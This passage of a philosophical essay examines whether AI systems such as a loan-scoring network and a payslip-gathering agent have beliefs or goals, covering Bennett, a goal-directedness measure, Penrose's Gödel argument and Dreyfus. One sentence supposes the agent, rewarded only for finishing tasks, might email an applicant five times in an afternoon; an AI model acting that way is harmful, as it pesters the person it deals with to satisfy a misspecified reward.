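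The size of the table also matters. If a person had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each turn, and made twenty remarks, the conversation could go in 10⁶⁰ ways. That is far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so nobody will ever build the table. A language model can't be such a table either, because it has only billions of weights. If it replies sensibly over anything like that range of conversations, it must use the same internal processes to produce many different replies. Those processes might still not involve beliefs, but we can't dismiss the model by saying that it looks up its answers.

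### When one mechanism covers every case

The stricter version of the real-patterns test needs a way to decide when describing a system as having beliefs captures something that other descriptions miss. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett proposes the *unity condition*, under which an explanation by beliefs and goals is justified only if it unites a set of the system's actions that no single mechanical generalisation covers. A thermostat fails this condition because a single mechanism accounts for everything it does. Bennett thinks we can still learn something by treating the thermostat as though it had wants, but that the resulting explanation is false.

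An animal that hunts rabbits meets the condition. It may start from a sound, a smell or a glimpse of fur, and may then run, dig, swim or keep still. No description of its muscles and sense organs picks out just these episodes, but in all of them the animal had evidence that what it did would get it a rabbit. A chameleon that catches flies may be different. Bennett thinks we would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" if we discovered that one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explained every catch.

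Christopher Peacocke objected that, on this view, a creature with only one way of catching flies would not be trying to catch them. Bennett accepts this if the creature always makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. Donald Davidson thought the view would let us take away an animal's beliefs by discovering how it works. Bennett says Davidson misunderstood him, because the view depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether we know about it. So his condition avoids the awkward result that a network has beliefs for the applicant but not for the engineer.

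To decide whether behaviour comes from one mechanism, Bennett asks whether the inputs are all of one kind, and the outputs all of one kind, when we describe them without mentioning evidence or goals. A system can therefore run one algorithm, as a chess program does, or repeat the same kind of calculation for every fragment of text, as a language model does, without counting as one mechanism. The positions in which a chess program moves its queen out of danger may look nothing like one another. The payslip agent's emails and searches also differ, and they have in common that each seemed likely to obtain the payslips. So neither system seems to count as one mechanism, and both seem to pass Bennett's test. A critic could reply that "it plays the move with the highest rating" is a mechanical description that covers every chess move. It would then be unclear whether the rating replaces the goal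 of winning or is the form that goal takes inside a program.

The bank's network is a borderline case. Every input is the same form with different numbers in it, and every output is a score. Bennett counts cases as the work of one mechanism if they differ only in the settings of a few parameters, but this form contains several dozen numbers whose effects on the score depend on one another.

Bennett says that a system with beliefs and goals does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. Block described a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another, and compared the second state to wanting a nickel. Bennett objects that the machine never does anything *in order to get* a nickel. Similarly, the bank's network returns a score of 0.31 without comparing what would happen if it returned 0.15. The bank wants to avoid losses and uses the score to do so.

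In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that even the goals of more autonomous systems come from people. Her example is a program that monitors users' mental health and overestimates their risk of self-harm when it is uncertain. We can't fully explain the overestimates without mentioning that the program's designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. But a goal can belong to a system even if it came from somewhere else, just as employees often get their goals from their managers. Popa also accepts that AI systems can pursue goals. The bank's network differs from her example because it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

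Surprisingly, the lookup table meets the unity condition. Suppose it always steers the conversation away from Aunt Bertha's age. It does this in response to countless different remarks, using a separate entry for each conversation, and no mechanical generalisation about strings of letters covers them all. Bennett adds that what the cases have in common must not be a coincidence, since a coincidence wouldn't help us predict new cases. He imagines a man who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, that all happen to have the same system of local government. We couldn't use this fact to predict his opinion of another city with that system. But the table's programmers put in all those entries to make it avoid the subject, and Bennett allows that a designer's purpose can make the explanation genuine.

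He doesn't claim that meeting the unity condition is enough for having beliefs, and he suggests that the internal routes from input to output may matter too. Perhaps two responses that serve the same goal should be more likely to share some machinery than two that serve different goals. The lookup table would fail this test, because its entries share a route only when the conversations begin the same way. If this tentative suggestion is right, belief depends partly on what happens inside a system, as the representational account holds.

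| System | Instrumental account | Real-patterns account | Representational account | Bennett's unity condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Passes if beating chance is enough | Has a pattern, but a simple rule captures it better | Fails, except on a very loose notion of representation | Fails |
| Chess program | Passes | Passes | Has a good candidate for beliefs in its record of the board | Seems to pass |
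| Lookup table | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes, but may fail the further test of shared machinery |
| Loan network | Passes if beating chance is enough | Has a pattern, but belief talk adds little | Unclear for beliefs; no obvious goal | Borderline, and doesn't act to bring anything about |
| Language-model agent | Passes | Seems to pass | Depends on its internal states | Seems to pass |

### Measuring goal-directedness

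The instrumental account requires predictions based on goals to be good, and we can measure how good they are. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a formal measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), on Dennett's idea. MEG compares how well we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal with how well we could predict it by guessing at random.

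A *utility function* represents the goal by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A *policy* gives the probability that the system will choose each option in each situation. To avoid counting only perfect decision-makers as goal-directed, MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that a system could achieve. For each one they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the system except how successfully it pursues the goal. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does:

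MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and π′ is one of the most random policies just described. D is a decision, Pa is the information available when the system makes it, and n is the number of options. The sum is over all decisions, E is the average over what the system actually does, and "max" means using the π′ that gives the highest result.

In the simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which has cheese on it. The cheese is equally likely to be on either square, and the mouse can tell which. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The policy that predicts it best also goes to the cheese 90% of the time, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Treating each choice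 as a coin flip would give ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 *nats* (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, one that gets the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always gets it scores 0.69. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37, the same as one that gets it 90% of the time, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative.

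They also tested the measure on simulated agents that had to cross a small grid to a target without falling off a cliff. An agent that moved at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 for the intended goal, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20. Among agents that acted optimally, widening the target from one square to three cut the score from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it.

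A device with a table of twenty lines could replace the mouse. Each line gives the position of the cheese, a digit from 0 to 9, and a direction, which is towards the cheese for the digits 0 to 8 and away from it for 9. The device picks a digit at random, finds the matching line and moves in that direction. It gets the cheese 90% of the time, so it scores 0.37, the same as the mouse. The scores must match because the formula depends only on the policy, not on how the system carries it out.

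On the instrumental account, the table wants the cheese as much as the mouse does. The real-patterns account can't distinguish them by their behaviour either. The stricter version of that account compares the goal with other short descriptions as well as with random guessing, but the score compares it only with random guessing. The score therefore doesn't reflect the fact that "Go towards the cheese unless the digit is 9" predicts the table's behaviour better than any goal does. On the representational account, the score doesn't settle the question, because the mouse may have a brain state that stands for the cheese and guides its search, while the table only matches an input to a line. If one simple link between the side the cheese is on and the direction of movement explains everything the mouse does, Bennett would deny that either the mouse or the table has a goal, even if they got the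 cheese every time.

The score also depends on which outcomes we consider. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always responds to a given input in the same way gets the maximum score if we treat its own outputs as the goal and allow enough utility functions. They say that measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces would therefore not be very informative. The bank's network would also get a perfect score for the goal of printing exactly the numbers it prints. Measuring how far its decisions serve the goal of reducing the bank's losses would be more informative, but a table listing the same decisions would get the same score.

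## Penrose: the claim that understanding is not computation

On the instrumental, real-patterns and representational accounts, a system can have beliefs even if it only runs a program. The mathematician Roger Penrose thinks no program could understand anything, and understanding may be necessary for belief. He argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no program could reproduce human mathematical understanding. The philosopher John Lucas had published a similar argument in 1961, and both relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

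### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, stated precisely enough that a program can check whether something is a proof. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. According to Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about whole numbers.

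To find such a statement for a system F, Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which let him treat facts about proofs as facts about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, G(F), that is true if and only if no number codes a proof of G(F) in F. If F proved G(F), some number would code that proof. F can check whether a given number codes a proof of G(F), so it would also prove that such a number exists. This contradicts G(F), which would make F inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, no number codes a proof of G(F), and G(F) is true. If F is also sound, we can safely add G(F) to its axioms, but the larger system has a new Gödel sentence.

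Penrose uses a version about computer programs, which Feferman restates in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (1995). Some programs never stop. A program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run for ever, and we can see why. Penrose numbers all the programs that take a number as input, and supposes that a program A detects cases like this. Given the numbers *q* and *n*, A stops only if program *q* would never stop on input *n*.

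One program takes any number *n* and runs A on the pair (*n*, *n*). It must be somewhere on the list, say at number *k*. Given the input *k*, program *k* runs A on (*k*, *k*). If A stopped, program *k* would stop too, but A is supposed to stop only if program *k* doesn't. So A never stops on (*k*, *k*). We have therefore worked out that program *k* runs for ever on input *k*, which A cannot establish because it never stops.

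### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas and Penrose use the theorem to argue that no formal system could match a human mathematician. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the mathematics I can establish.
2. I can see that F is sound.
3. A sound system is consistent, so I can see that G(F) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G(F).
5. I can therefore establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

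Every program that generates theorems corresponds to a formal system, so the conclusion would apply to all programs, including neural networks. The logician Feferman found several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, such as confusing consistency with a stronger property, but he thought that correcting them would leave Penrose's case largely unchanged. Steps 3 and 4 are Gödel's theorem, and most of the dispute is about step 2.

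Without step 2, I can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F can prove this too. To prove something that F can't, I have to know that F is consistent.

*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a formal system is consistent. Let F be Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, as an extra axiom. F is consistent if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, so anyone who could tell that F was consistent could settle the conjecture. Penrose might reply that an ideal mathematician could settle it eventually. But no program can tell, for every formal system, whether it is consistent, so to assume that the ideal mathematician can is to assume what Penrose's argument is meant to prove.

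Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion. In 1951 he said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could settle. He believed the mind surpasses every machine, but didn't think he had proved it.

Koellner tests these claims in a formal theory of what machines can prove, what an ideal human mind could prove, and what is true. Gödel's either-or conclusion is a theorem of this theory. However, William Reinhardt showed that the theory also allows the ideal mind to be a machine, and Timothy Carlson showed that it even allows the mind to know that it is one. But the mind cannot know *which* machine it is. Similarly, we can know that some raffle ticket will win without knowing which one. Penrose's first argument supports only the conclusion that mathematicians don't use a "knowably sound algorithm", so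 they might still use a sound one that they cannot recognise as sound.

### A system too complicated to recognise

Penrose finds this implausible. He argues that we could see that each axiom of F was true and each rule valid, because mathematicians would hardly rely on rules they found dubious.

Chalmers objects that F could be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no", rather than a simple list of axioms. Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but a single rule might be as complicated as the entire program. The bank's network is much simpler than a brain, yet nobody can tell from its weights whether it will always score applicants correctly. So a mathematician might use a sound procedure without being able to check that it is sound.

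In a reply to Chalmers and eight other critics, Penrose (1996) accepts that an unrecognisable algorithm is logically possible but thinks it could hardly have evolved. Mathematicians can see the truth of Gödel sentences that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove, and this ability was no use to our remote ancestors. He suggests that natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which mathematicians later applied to new problems. This is a sensible account of how we came to do mathematics, but the general capacity could just as well be computational.

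Penrose also argues that if people built a mathematical robot, the algorithm would not stay unknown. The robot's final program might be unimaginably complicated, but its builders would know the learning procedures that produced it and could work out its formal system from them. But it is harder to know that a system is sound than to write it down. The bank's engineers know how they trained their network and have a copy of every weight, but they can't infer from this that its scores are right.

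### Whether we can know that we are sound

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which Chalmers considers more interesting and which doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Suppose again that F captures all my mathematical methods, and call this supposition "I am F". Since I trust my methods, I conclude that F is sound. The system F′, which adds the statement "I am F" to F, is then sound too, so I can see that its Gödel sentence is true. F′ includes all my methods and the supposition, so it should be able to prove whatever I can establish from them. But by Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence if it is sound, so Penrose concludes that I am not F.

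Chalmers thinks the mistake is to assume that I know I am sound. He constructs a sentence that is true if and only if I do not believe it. If I believed it, I would believe something false. So if I am sound, I don't believe it, and it is true. But if I *know* I am sound, I can follow this reasoning and come to believe the sentence, which makes it false. This contradiction doesn't depend on my being a formal system, so it would also arise for a mind that wasn't a computer. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but can't be completely certain of it.

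In reply, Penrose restricts the argument to statements that a particular program never stops. He imagines a system that believes all the true statements of this kind and no others. The system can recognise that its beliefs are reliable without contradicting itself, because Chalmers's sentence is not about whether a program stops, so the system doesn't have to take a view on it. This shows that knowing one's own soundness is not always paradoxical, but it doesn't yet show that the rest of the second argument is valid.

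Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examines Penrose's second argument, which needs a notion of truth that applies even to statements about truth. Such notions easily lead to paradoxes like that of the liar, so Koellner uses a theory called DTK that avoids them. In DTK the argument fails, and nobody can prove or refute either half of Gödel's either-or conclusion.

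Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defend the two steps that Koellner rejects, interpreting the formulas in those steps as being about arithmetic. Their *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024) then derives the weaker result that every formal system differs from the human mind in what it can establish. But the difference might be that the system proves arithmetical statements that no human could know, in which case, they show, no human could know that the system was consistent. So even this sympathetic version of the argument doesn't rule out a machine that is better at mathematics than we are.

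### Mathematicians who make mistakes

Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent systems, which can prove every statement, including their own Gödel sentences. So it wouldn't apply to a machine that sometimes contradicted itself, and it may not apply to mathematicians either. Penrose attributes this objection to Alan Turing. Some of Penrose's critics repeat it, citing Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem and Gottlob Frege's theory of sets, which turned out to be inconsistent.

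Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such errors. Kempe's attempt supplied an important part of the proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found in 1976. Penrose's argument is about what mathematicians could see in principle, with enough time and care. Chalmers agrees that errors are not the main problem. If they were, unsound reasoning would be the only reason we can see that Gödel sentences are true, which seems unlikely.

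But the argument is then about an ideal mathematician. The ideal mind in Koellner's theory knows every truth of logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. No actual person knows all of these. Penrose admits it may seem reasonable to think that real mathematicians are computational and only the ideal they aim at is not. But he asks how they could then get as close to it as they do. A possible answer is that a fallible program can also find and correct many of its mistakes, even though it can never settle every question.

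One can reject Penrose's argument without believing that the mind is a computer. Feferman considers that view extremely implausible, because mathematicians find proofs through insight and inspiration, for which there are no general rules. But he says Penrose's argument doesn't strengthen his own conviction that the mind isn't a computer.

### Programs that prove hard theorems

Penrose's main claim is that for any program there is some truth that mathematicians could in principle recognise and the program could not. This is compatible with programs proving hard theorems, since a program that lists all the proofs in a formal system one by one will eventually reach every theorem of that system. If a language model proved a theorem that had defeated mathematicians for decades, the proof would be good evidence of what the model can do, provided that specialists or a proof-checking program had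 verified it. A manuscript that only the model's developer had seen would be weaker evidence. But no number of verified proofs could refute Penrose's claim, because there could still be some other truth that the program can't recognise. Failures wouldn't confirm the claim either, since a program may just have run out of time or memory.

It would not be enough for a program to go beyond the system it started with. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but the stronger second-order arithmetic can prove it, third-order arithmetic can prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on. A programmer could write a program that moves up this series by itself. Feferman agrees with Penrose that no single procedure fixed in advance covers all the ways of extending a system like this, but nobody has shown that a person could cover them all.

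The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person says or writes in a lifetime is finite, so some program could produce it. Penrose answers that by this reasoning we could never infer a physical theory from a finite number of observations. He adds that a store of answers would have to be exponentially larger than the person's output, and that whoever filled it with correct answers would need to understand the questions. This is a good reply if the program is like Block's lookup table, but a language model isn't a lookup table.

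Penrose also made two predictions about performance that don't follow from Gödel's theorem. In 1996 he did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently and intelligently as the robot in his book seemed to. He also expected that sensitive questioning would eventually expose most computers' lack of understanding. Language models now converse fluently about mathematics and much else, so he was wrong about fluency. The other prediction is harder to test, because he didn't say how much questioning it would take.

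### Mathematical understanding and ordinary beliefs

Even if Penrose is right that no program could have all of our mathematical understanding, the bank's network might still believe that the applicant missed two repayments. Koellner points out that the question he examines is only about mathematical outputs, not abilities such as being creative or falling in love. To show that a program has no beliefs at all, we would need a further premise, for example that nothing can have beliefs without the kind of understanding that lets people recognise Gödel sentences as true.

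Animals are a problem for this premise. The rabbit-hunting animal in Bennett's example seems to believe there is a rabbit nearby and to want to catch it, but it knows no mathematics. Penrose could say that animals have some non-computational understanding too, and that mathematics is just where we can prove people have it. This would fit his view that evolution favoured a general capacity. But then he would need a different reason to think the animal's brain does more than compute, because it can catch a rabbit without recognising any truth that a formal system can't prove.

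He could also appeal to consciousness, which he thinks depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, some critics doubt that his argument supports any such claim about consciousness. Chalmers asks why quantum processes in the brain should produce consciousness if computation can't. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that every belief requires consciousness, since people can believe things without thinking about them.

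The accounts of belief don't supply the missing premise either. If the payslip agent's behaviour is easiest to predict from its goals, that holds even if the agent can't see that a Gödel sentence is true. On the representational account, the agent could have the internal states that belief requires without being able to establish every truth that a mathematician can. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, Bishop (2021) does claim that computation cannot understand anything, but he combines Penrose's argument with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about following rules for manipulating symbols.

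## Dreyfus: know-how that is not a store of beliefs

Penrose looked to mathematics for something that people can do and programs cannot, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus looked to everyday skills, such as choosing a present or finding one's way around a room. *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001) reports that Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge at MIT in the early 1960s when his students told him that computers had made those theories obsolete. The RAND Corporation then hired him to evaluate its research on AI. He reported in 1964 that the programs could solve certain kinds of problem but gave no insight into intelligence.

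In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a revision of his 1972 book, Dreyfus (1992) argues that people cope with most situations through know-how, which isn't a store of beliefs and rules. If he is right, programmers can't give a computer common sense by adding more facts. Beliefs would also explain less of what people do.

### Four assumptions behind early AI

Dreyfus's first target was *symbolic AI*, in which programmers wrote facts as strings of symbols, along with rules for deriving new strings from old ones. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose programs solved puzzles and proved theorems in logic, thought human minds work the same way. Dreyfus traced their confidence to four assumptions.

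The *biological assumption* is that the brain works, at some level, with something like on/off switches. Neurons fire in all-or-nothing bursts, but this makes the brain a digital computer only if each burst stands for a symbol. If the *rate* of firing carries the information, the brain is an analogue device, and Dreyfus thought the evidence favoured the analogue view. He added that even a digital brain might be a network of randomly connected neurons that follows no program of rules.

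According to the *psychological assumption*, the mind applies formal rules to pieces of information. Dreyfus thinks this sounds plausible mainly because "information" is ambiguous. People process information in the everyday sense when they learn meaningful things and draw conclusions from them. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, however, a bit is the amount of information a receiver needs to identify one of two equally likely alternatives, and a nonsensical message can contain as many bits as a sensible one. So we can't conclude that people operate on bits just because they process information in the everyday sense.

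Someone could give up that claim and still make the *epistemological assumption* that formal rules can express everything people understand. For example, a formula might describe how a cyclist leans into a bend even if she has never used the formula. Brey points out that if this assumption is true, a computer could reproduce intelligent behaviour without thinking as people do.

Both assumptions usually rest on the *ontological assumption* that the world consists of facts that hold independently of each other and of the situation. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, argues against this using the example of a hammer. A programmer can record that hammers are for hammering, but that fact leaves out how hammers relate to nails, what people build with them, and the skill it takes to use one.

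### Deciding what is relevant

Dreyfus used an example from his earlier book to show why a longer list of facts is no solution. Someone betting on a horse usually needs to consider only its age, jockey, past performance and competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. Experienced bettors recognise that such a fact matters when they come across it. A programmer could add goldenrod to the list, but anything might be relevant to anything else.

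Extra facts can even make a symbolic program worse. To use them, it has to classify the situation, search for facts that could matter in situations of that kind, and work out which ones matter now. The more facts it has, the longer this takes. By contrast, Dreyfus observes that the more we know about someone, the more easily we recall whatever else is relevant.

Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, suggested storing descriptions of typical situations, such as birthday parties, that listed only the facts that normally matter. He called these descriptions *frames*. But a program also has to recognise which frame applies. If it needs a second frame to do that, it will need a third to choose the second, and so on.

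Dreyfus also imagines a baseball manager who replaces one batter with another late in a game. The new batter wins the game, but the team's owner complains that, according to the computer, he has a lower batting average than the batter he replaced. The manager answers that the new batter has the higher average in day games. The owner replies that he has the lower average against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. All of these statistics are correct, and the manager couldn't learn which to rely on by collecting more of them.

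Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s, was the most ambitious attempt to write down common sense. One of Lenat's examples shows how much a reader has to know: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" is the dog, but if the second sentence were "She pressed her nose up against it," then "it" would be the window. Lenat planned to supply the missing knowledge to Cyc as facts. Dreyfus thought that readers instead imagine standing at the window, and draw on their feelings and their experience of getting close to things.

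### Skill without rules

Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an expert on operations research, described how people acquire skills. A beginner at chess follows rules about features that anyone can identify, such as the number of pieces on each side. With more experience, she notices things that depend on the whole position, such as weakness on the king's side. She then learns to choose a goal and look for whatever bears on it. Later she sees straight away where the game is heading, and eventually the right move just occurs to her.

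Dreyfus sees no reason to think that the grandmaster still unconsciously follows the beginner's rules. Thinking so would be like saying that people who learned to cycle with training wheels still use invisible ones.

Social skills work the same way. Dreyfus borrows an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described a society in which people must return gifts, but handing back an identical object at once amounts to a refusal. Its members know what to give and when without first checking whether the occasion fits a definition. They may state rules when something goes wrong, but that doesn't show that those rules guided them when things went well.

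What we notice also depends on our bodies and needs. People ignore the dust in a room unless they are janitors, and ignore the windows unless it is hot. A person's concerns affect what she notices all the time, whereas a program has to consult its list of objectives at intervals to evaluate its options. Dreyfus even denies that a skilled person needs a mental representation of her goal. She feels a tension when things are not quite right and moves to reduce it. He compares her to a pilot whose radio beacon gives a signal only when the plane strays off course.

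### Neural networks, reinforcement and robots

The argument so far is about hand-written programs. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that researchers had abandoned neural networks too early. Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that the simplest networks, which have no inner layers, cannot compute certain functions, and many people wrongly took this to discredit all networks.

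Dreyfus also used networks to answer critics who said that only symbols and rules could explain intelligent behaviour. A trained network responds suitably to situations although nobody has given it rules for them. Dreyfus cited NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. Researchers trained it several times from different starting weights and found no consistent set of higher-level features. He took this as some evidence that a skill doesn't require a theory of its subject. He also withdrew his 1988 argument that a network's units can't have learned stable features because each correction changes them. He now admitted that a network that had learned the right features would not need further correction.

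But he doubted that networks would generalise as people do. He told an unsourced story about an army network trained to spot tanks among trees. It seemed to work, but it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day. The shadows were a real feature of the photographs, so the network was wrong only by the standards of people who wanted to find tanks. He also thought that in supervised learning the person who chooses the examples supplies most of the intelligence. If conditions change suddenly, as they did in the 1973 oil crisis, the network has no way to detect that its training no longer applies.

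He was more hopeful about *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. One program had played hundreds of thousands of games of backgammon against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. But ordinary life has no rules that define success, as backgammon does. People can do without such rules because their needs and emotions give them a sense of whether they are acting appropriately.

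This left AI researchers with a dilemma. If they wrote a symbolic program, they would have to state as beliefs everything that people understand just by being human. If they built a machine that learned, it would have to share enough human concerns to generalise in human ways. Dreyfus thought both approaches were extremely unlikely to succeed.

By 2007 some researchers were building systems with Dreyfus's criticisms in mind. Rodney Brooks made insect-like robots that relied on their sensors instead of an internal map, and Philip Agre helped write a program that played a video game by responding to objects according to their current role. Dreyfus objected that the designers had decided in advance which features could matter. He preferred Walter Freeman's model of the rabbit's sense of smell, in which learning one new odour changes the brain's patterns of response to all the others. But even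 a program based on Freeman's model would need a detailed description of a human body, with our desires, pains and cultural background, and he thought nobody had a chance of building that.

### What the argument implies about language models

The argument against writing down common sense doesn't apply to language models, because nobody gives them a catalogue of facts. They also don't have to choose a frame before looking up what is relevant. If a user mentions the jockey's fight with the owner, a current model processes those words together with the rest of the prompt and will usually take them into account.

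Dreyfus's claims about learning machines have fared worse. A critic had mentioned Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind from birth and couldn't use her hands to read Braille, but gained common sense from books read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, social skills and a body that could move around, and that these might be necessary for learning common sense even from books. A language model has no such body, but it can usually work out what Mary wanted. It seems to get its human sense of relevance from the people who wrote its training text, but that still means a system can acquire much of that sense without having a body or needs of its own.

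His point about changing conditions still applies to the bank's network. Its weights are fixed, so if a recession made short employment much riskier than it was in the old files, the network would keep scoring people the same way until somebody noticed.

The problem of rewards is only partly solved. Developers can now train a model on people's ratings of its answers instead of writing a rule for appropriate behaviour, but the ratings cover only what the raters saw. If training rewarded the payslip agent for finishing tasks and no rater penalised pestering, it might email the applicant five times in an afternoon, whereas a person would probably feel awkward after the second email.

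It is less clear that an agent must share our concerns to have any goals. *What is it like to be a bot?*, a paper about GPT-4, proposes that a system has a subjective world when its behaviour makes sense as organised around lasting things, and not just as a response to what is present at the moment. A thermostat fails this condition because it responds only to the current temperature. An agent that kept track of the applicant and her missing payslips for a week could meet it without caring about anything that people care about.

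### If experts do not act on beliefs either

Suppose the loan officer has read applications for twenty years. On Dreyfus's account, she may see at a glance that this one is a bad risk. When the applicant asks why, she mentions the missed repayments and the debt because she learned to check them as a trainee. She is sincere, but she came up with these reasons after deciding. A trainee who still works through a checklist would make worse decisions but explain them more accurately.

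If Dreyfus's argument shows that current algorithms have no intentional level, it shows much the same about experienced officers. A trained network that goes straight from a situation to a response is closer to his picture of an expert than any rule-based program is. His work therefore gives us little reason to expect an explanation in terms of beliefs from the officer but not from the network. He could still say that only the officer has needs and lives in a world she shares with the applicant.

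Dreyfus is attacking the idea that a system of implicit beliefs underlies everyday understanding, which is close to the representational account. His argument leaves room for beliefs on some other accounts. On Dennett's account, a grandmaster who moves her queen without thinking still believed it was in danger if attributing that belief to her is a good way to predict what she does.

Inferring what causes a skilled action from how it feels is also risky. NETtalk may show that a skill doesn't need rules, but people could still be using rules without noticing. Refusing a loan is also not much like riding a bicycle, because the officer can check her first impression against the file before she signs. Dreyfus says in a note that grandmasters similarly check the consequences of a move before they make it. If the officer does check, the reasons she gives may well be the ones she acted on.

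The philosopher John McDowell made a more general reply in a debate with Dreyfus published in 2007. He agreed that skilled people often act without deliberating, but argued that their actions still involve concepts and reasons, since a reason doesn't have to be a thought that comes before the action. Someone who catches a frisbee may not think about it at all, but she knows what she is doing and can say why she did it, even if only that she felt like it. A dog may catch the frisbee just as well, but it can't consider whether it had a reason to.

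Dreyfus answered that people use their ability to give reasons only sometimes, and that this doesn't show it is always operating. McDowell's view does explain how the officer could refuse the loan for a reason even if she decided at a glance. But it doesn't guarantee that she names that reason correctly, and experiments suggest that people sometimes don't.

The bank's network can't answer the question "why?", so McDowell's reply doesn't apply to it. A language model can answer, but we would have to check whether the reason it gives influenced its decision.

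### Beliefs and shared forms of life

A related argument concludes that a machine's reports of its own beliefs are meaningless. It starts from what we imply when we say that somebody knows or believes something. If we say that a child knows how to count, we expect her to do more than count five bricks correctly once. She should also lay enough plates for five people and object when someone skips a number. These actions don't look or sound alike, but they belong together because of the part that counting plays in the human activities that Ludwig Wittgenstein called a *form of life*. We say that the child knows how to count when nothing else could explain what she does.

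If this argument is right, we can't be as confident about machine learning systems. An image network that has correctly labelled thousands of buses may also label a meaningless pattern as a bus, so there was always another possible explanation for its successes. A programmer could make it print "I believe this is a bus", but we couldn't expect from it what we would expect from a person who said that. We can say an alarm clock knows when to go off only because it does so little that we imply almost nothing by saying so.

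This is convincing for the bank's network, which uses the missed repayments only to compute a score, but less convincing for language models. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that a chess computer's "beliefs" are confined to the game, while language models have belief-like states about a much wider range of subjects. A model that reports two missed repayments may also be able to calculate the arrears, draft a reminder and correct a colleague's summary, and people can test how reliably it does these things.

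Animals are also a problem for the argument. Bennett's rabbit hunter doesn't share our form of life, but we can still say it believes there is a rabbit nearby. It can't believe a repayment is late, because it takes no part in lending. So a difference in forms of life may limit which beliefs a system can have without making every report of its beliefs meaningless. If a language model wrote "we believe that the repayments would be beyond your means" and then recommended a larger loan given the same file, we would have good grounds to dismiss the sentence as a stock phrase.

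## Searle and Wakefield: symbols and determinate meaning

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough to give a system thoughts about anything. His argument would apply even to a program that conversed perfectly, unlike Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, which depends on there being something programs can't do. Jerome Wakefield's 2003 paper rejects Searle's argument and offers a different one. If Wakefield is right, the program the bank's network runs can't determine what the network's states are about, or whether they are about anything.

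### The Chinese room

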